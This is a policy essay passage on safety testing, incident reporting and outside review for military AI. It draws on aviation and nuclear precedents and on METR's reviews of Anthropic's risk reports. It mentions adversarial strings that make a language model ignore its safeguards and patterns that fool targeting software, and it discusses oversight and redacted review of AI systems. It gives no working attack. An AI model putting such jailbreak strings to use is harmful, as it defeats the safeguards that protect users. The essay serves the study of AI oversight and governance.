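Deciding what a system must do to pass is the hard part, which engineers call the specification problem. A reactor designer can set a maximum fuel temperature and test whether a cooling system keeps the fuel below it. Nobody has an equally precise rule for complying with the laws of war, because compliance depends on who is near the target and the military advantage expected from the attack. Two armies could both report that their systems "passed", one after testing on open farmland and the other in a crowded city. Horowitz and Scharre expected common testing standards for military AI to be unenforceable and unverifiable, but they thought such standards could still give like-minded states something to organise around.

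Tests of single systems also miss weaknesses that appear only when several autonomous systems operate together. CNAS (2025) warned of these weaknesses and urged the American armed services to build a joint framework for finding them. The problem is harder between rival states. A patrol drone programmed to follow intruders and a foreign drone programmed to turn towards pursuers could each pass every national test, then cause a crisis when they meet. Both governments' reports could be completely honest and still give readers no warning of the danger.

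A modest standard for reporting would be easier to agree on. One author in Hatz's review, drawing on nuclear power and aviation, recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents. Armies could do the same. If Norvia had listed "system recommended a civilian vehicle" as a reportable event, an officer who decided after a strike that such a recommendation was too minor to record would be breaking a rule.

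### Regulators inside the armed forces

Several of the works Hatz reviewed call for one body outside the developers with a clear mandate to audit AI systems or respond to incidents. Military aviation may be the best precedent within a defence ministry. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 a public review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show it was safe to fly, was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Britain then set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying and is separate from the people who buy and operate the aircraft.

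The Nimrod's safety case was in effect a safety certificate, and it failed even though the people who wrote it had every reason to want the aircraft to be safe. They assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Japan's nuclear regulator made a similar assumption about severe accidents. Britain's Ministry of Defence responded to the Nimrod failure by publishing a damning review and making its regulator more independent, so military ownership does not rule out such a response.

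An AI regulator would have a less clearly defined job, because programs are harder to count than aircraft and their suppliers often understand them better than the army does. The regulator might be tempted to treat human approval as proof that a system is safe. Danzig thought that keeping people "in the loop" offered little benefit and would offer less over time. To heed this warning, the regulator would have to measure how often officers catch wrong recommendations, which few commanders will welcome.

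### Sharing tests without sharing weaknesses

The case for a safety-only scheme depends heavily on whether armies can discuss safety without revealing capability. Wallin and Reddie think they can. AI companies publish much of their safety research while guarding their models' structure and training data, because finding out whether a system fails is different work from making it perform better. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish how they test military AI without describing particular systems. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to carry them out but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons.

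Information about a safety fault cannot always be separated from information about how to attack a system. The discoveries that Wallin and Reddie mention include strings of apparent gibberish that get a language model to ignore its safeguards when a user adds them to a request. Researchers who find such a string have found both a fault and an attack. AI systems are also similar enough that an attack on one can work on another. If Norvia described the pattern of paint that makes its program miss a tank, the pattern might fool its allies' programs too.

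Even a testing method that is safe to share could help an adversary militarily, a problem nuclear regulators do not face. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that better testing would make an adversary's weapons more effective as well as less prone to accidents, and that a government would have to decide whether it feared effective weapons or accidents more. A safer Russian power station does not leave Warsaw or Helsinki worse off militarily, but a Russian targeting program that stopped making mistakes could. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and co-authors in which spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

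Horowitz and Scharre would limit the damage by having states share only general information about testing procedures. But states that share only general information will get little useful advice in return, so they lose much of the practical reason to report. Commercial secrets are another barrier. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, and the companies that supply military AI also have a lot of proprietary information.

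### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

No government is known to have published a safety report on its military AI and then let outsiders compare it with the evidence. The nearest case comes from a civilian company, Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (August 2026) described at length the dangers its models might pose. One section covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because models that improve their successors could become dangerous faster than people can react.

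Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

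The public sentence matched the company's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the published report could not have known how close the judgment was.

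METR had far more access than any delegate to a nuclear review meeting. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

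Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might speed up its competitors. A defence ministry could give almost the same reason, with rival armies in place of competitors. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Under Article 27 of the nuclear convention, other states get no such warning when a government leaves something out.

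The company was more candid about another failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter), which worsened its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The company had presumably dealt with the gap by then, and such a fault is easier to admit than an open question about how fast its research is moving.

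In May, an outside review by METR (2026) also judged that the company's previous report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. This was a failure of analysis rather than candour, and careful readers could criticise it without finding a hidden document.

One company's report is limited evidence. Anthropic faces commercial competitors, not armies, and the disputed passage concerned the pace of civilian research instead of an accident. The company also invited its critics in, so it was probably more open than most, and METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of these points suggest that a defence ministry would be less forthcoming. If a company that shares its private report with an outside evaluator still publishes a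 more confident version, a ministry that shares nothing could do so more easily.

### Remedies short of inspection

Governments could publish short, declassified summaries of serious incidents. The Pentagon did this after the Patriot shootdowns, when its advisory Defense Science Board released a summary of a secret study in January 2005. The board found that the batteries operated largely automatically, that crews had learned to trust the software, and that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The Pentagon published the finding about the recognition equipment even though an enemy might have found it useful. Any army that buys an automated battery can learn from the finding about crews' trust in the software.

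The Patriot cases were impossible to hide because an ally had lost an aircraft. If a government could choose which incidents to summarise, it would tend to pick those already widely known. A scheme could reduce this bias by listing in advance which events require a summary and setting a date for releasing it, perhaps two years after the event, when the supplier may have replaced the faulty software. The government could still classify an incident as something milder, though its own investigators would know it had done so.

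Urgent warnings need a faster channel. Wallin and Reddie recommend the IAEA's incident exchange as a model, which lets more than 1,000 users from over 150 countries send emergency notices and ask for help. Governments could use a similar channel for AI to tell a neighbour that a stray drone was malfunctioning and to warn other owners of the same software. Rivals sometimes keep such arrangements going when little other cooperation remains. After the New START nuclear treaty broke down in 2023, Russia promised to continue giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Messages sent through the AI channel would probably be honest, since a government that has just lost a drone over the border has an immediate reason to explain itself, but they would not reveal weak testing at home.

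Allies could also review one another's systems before any wider scheme begins. They often buy from the same suppliers and may have to fight beside the system under review, so they can use each other's advice and have less to fear from sharing faults. Britain and the United States have long exchanged naval reactor technology as allies. These reviews would reassure the allies, but rivals are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and they might see the reviews as a private club for improving weapons. Hatz cites one author who concluded from the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Allies could partly address this concern by publishing their questions and review procedures from the beginning, even if they kept the answers secret.

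Cleared reviewers can check material that the public cannot see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could judge whether the redactions changed what readers would conclude. Competitors have also accepted the same reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

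The terms of a review matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers had only the internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A defence ministry with the same veto might use it on the first unfavourable review, and foreign readers would never know that the review had taken place.

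Four companies can share a reviewer because none of them expects another to attack it. Norvia would not give a rival's engineer access to its targeting program, and the rival would not believe an engineer whom Norvia had cleared. A workable compromise might be for a Norvian reviewer to publish a statement in a fixed format. She would list the kinds of evidence she had examined and what the ministry had refused to show her, and state whether her conclusions depended on anything she could not describe. Foreign governments could not check those conclusions, but they would know where the gaps in her review were, and the ministry could hide a gap only by deceiving or corrupting her.

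Norvia could still appoint a friendly reviewer. The other parties could make that harder by choosing the reviewer from a list of cleared Norvian experts, which would give them some influence over the review without letting any foreigner see the system.
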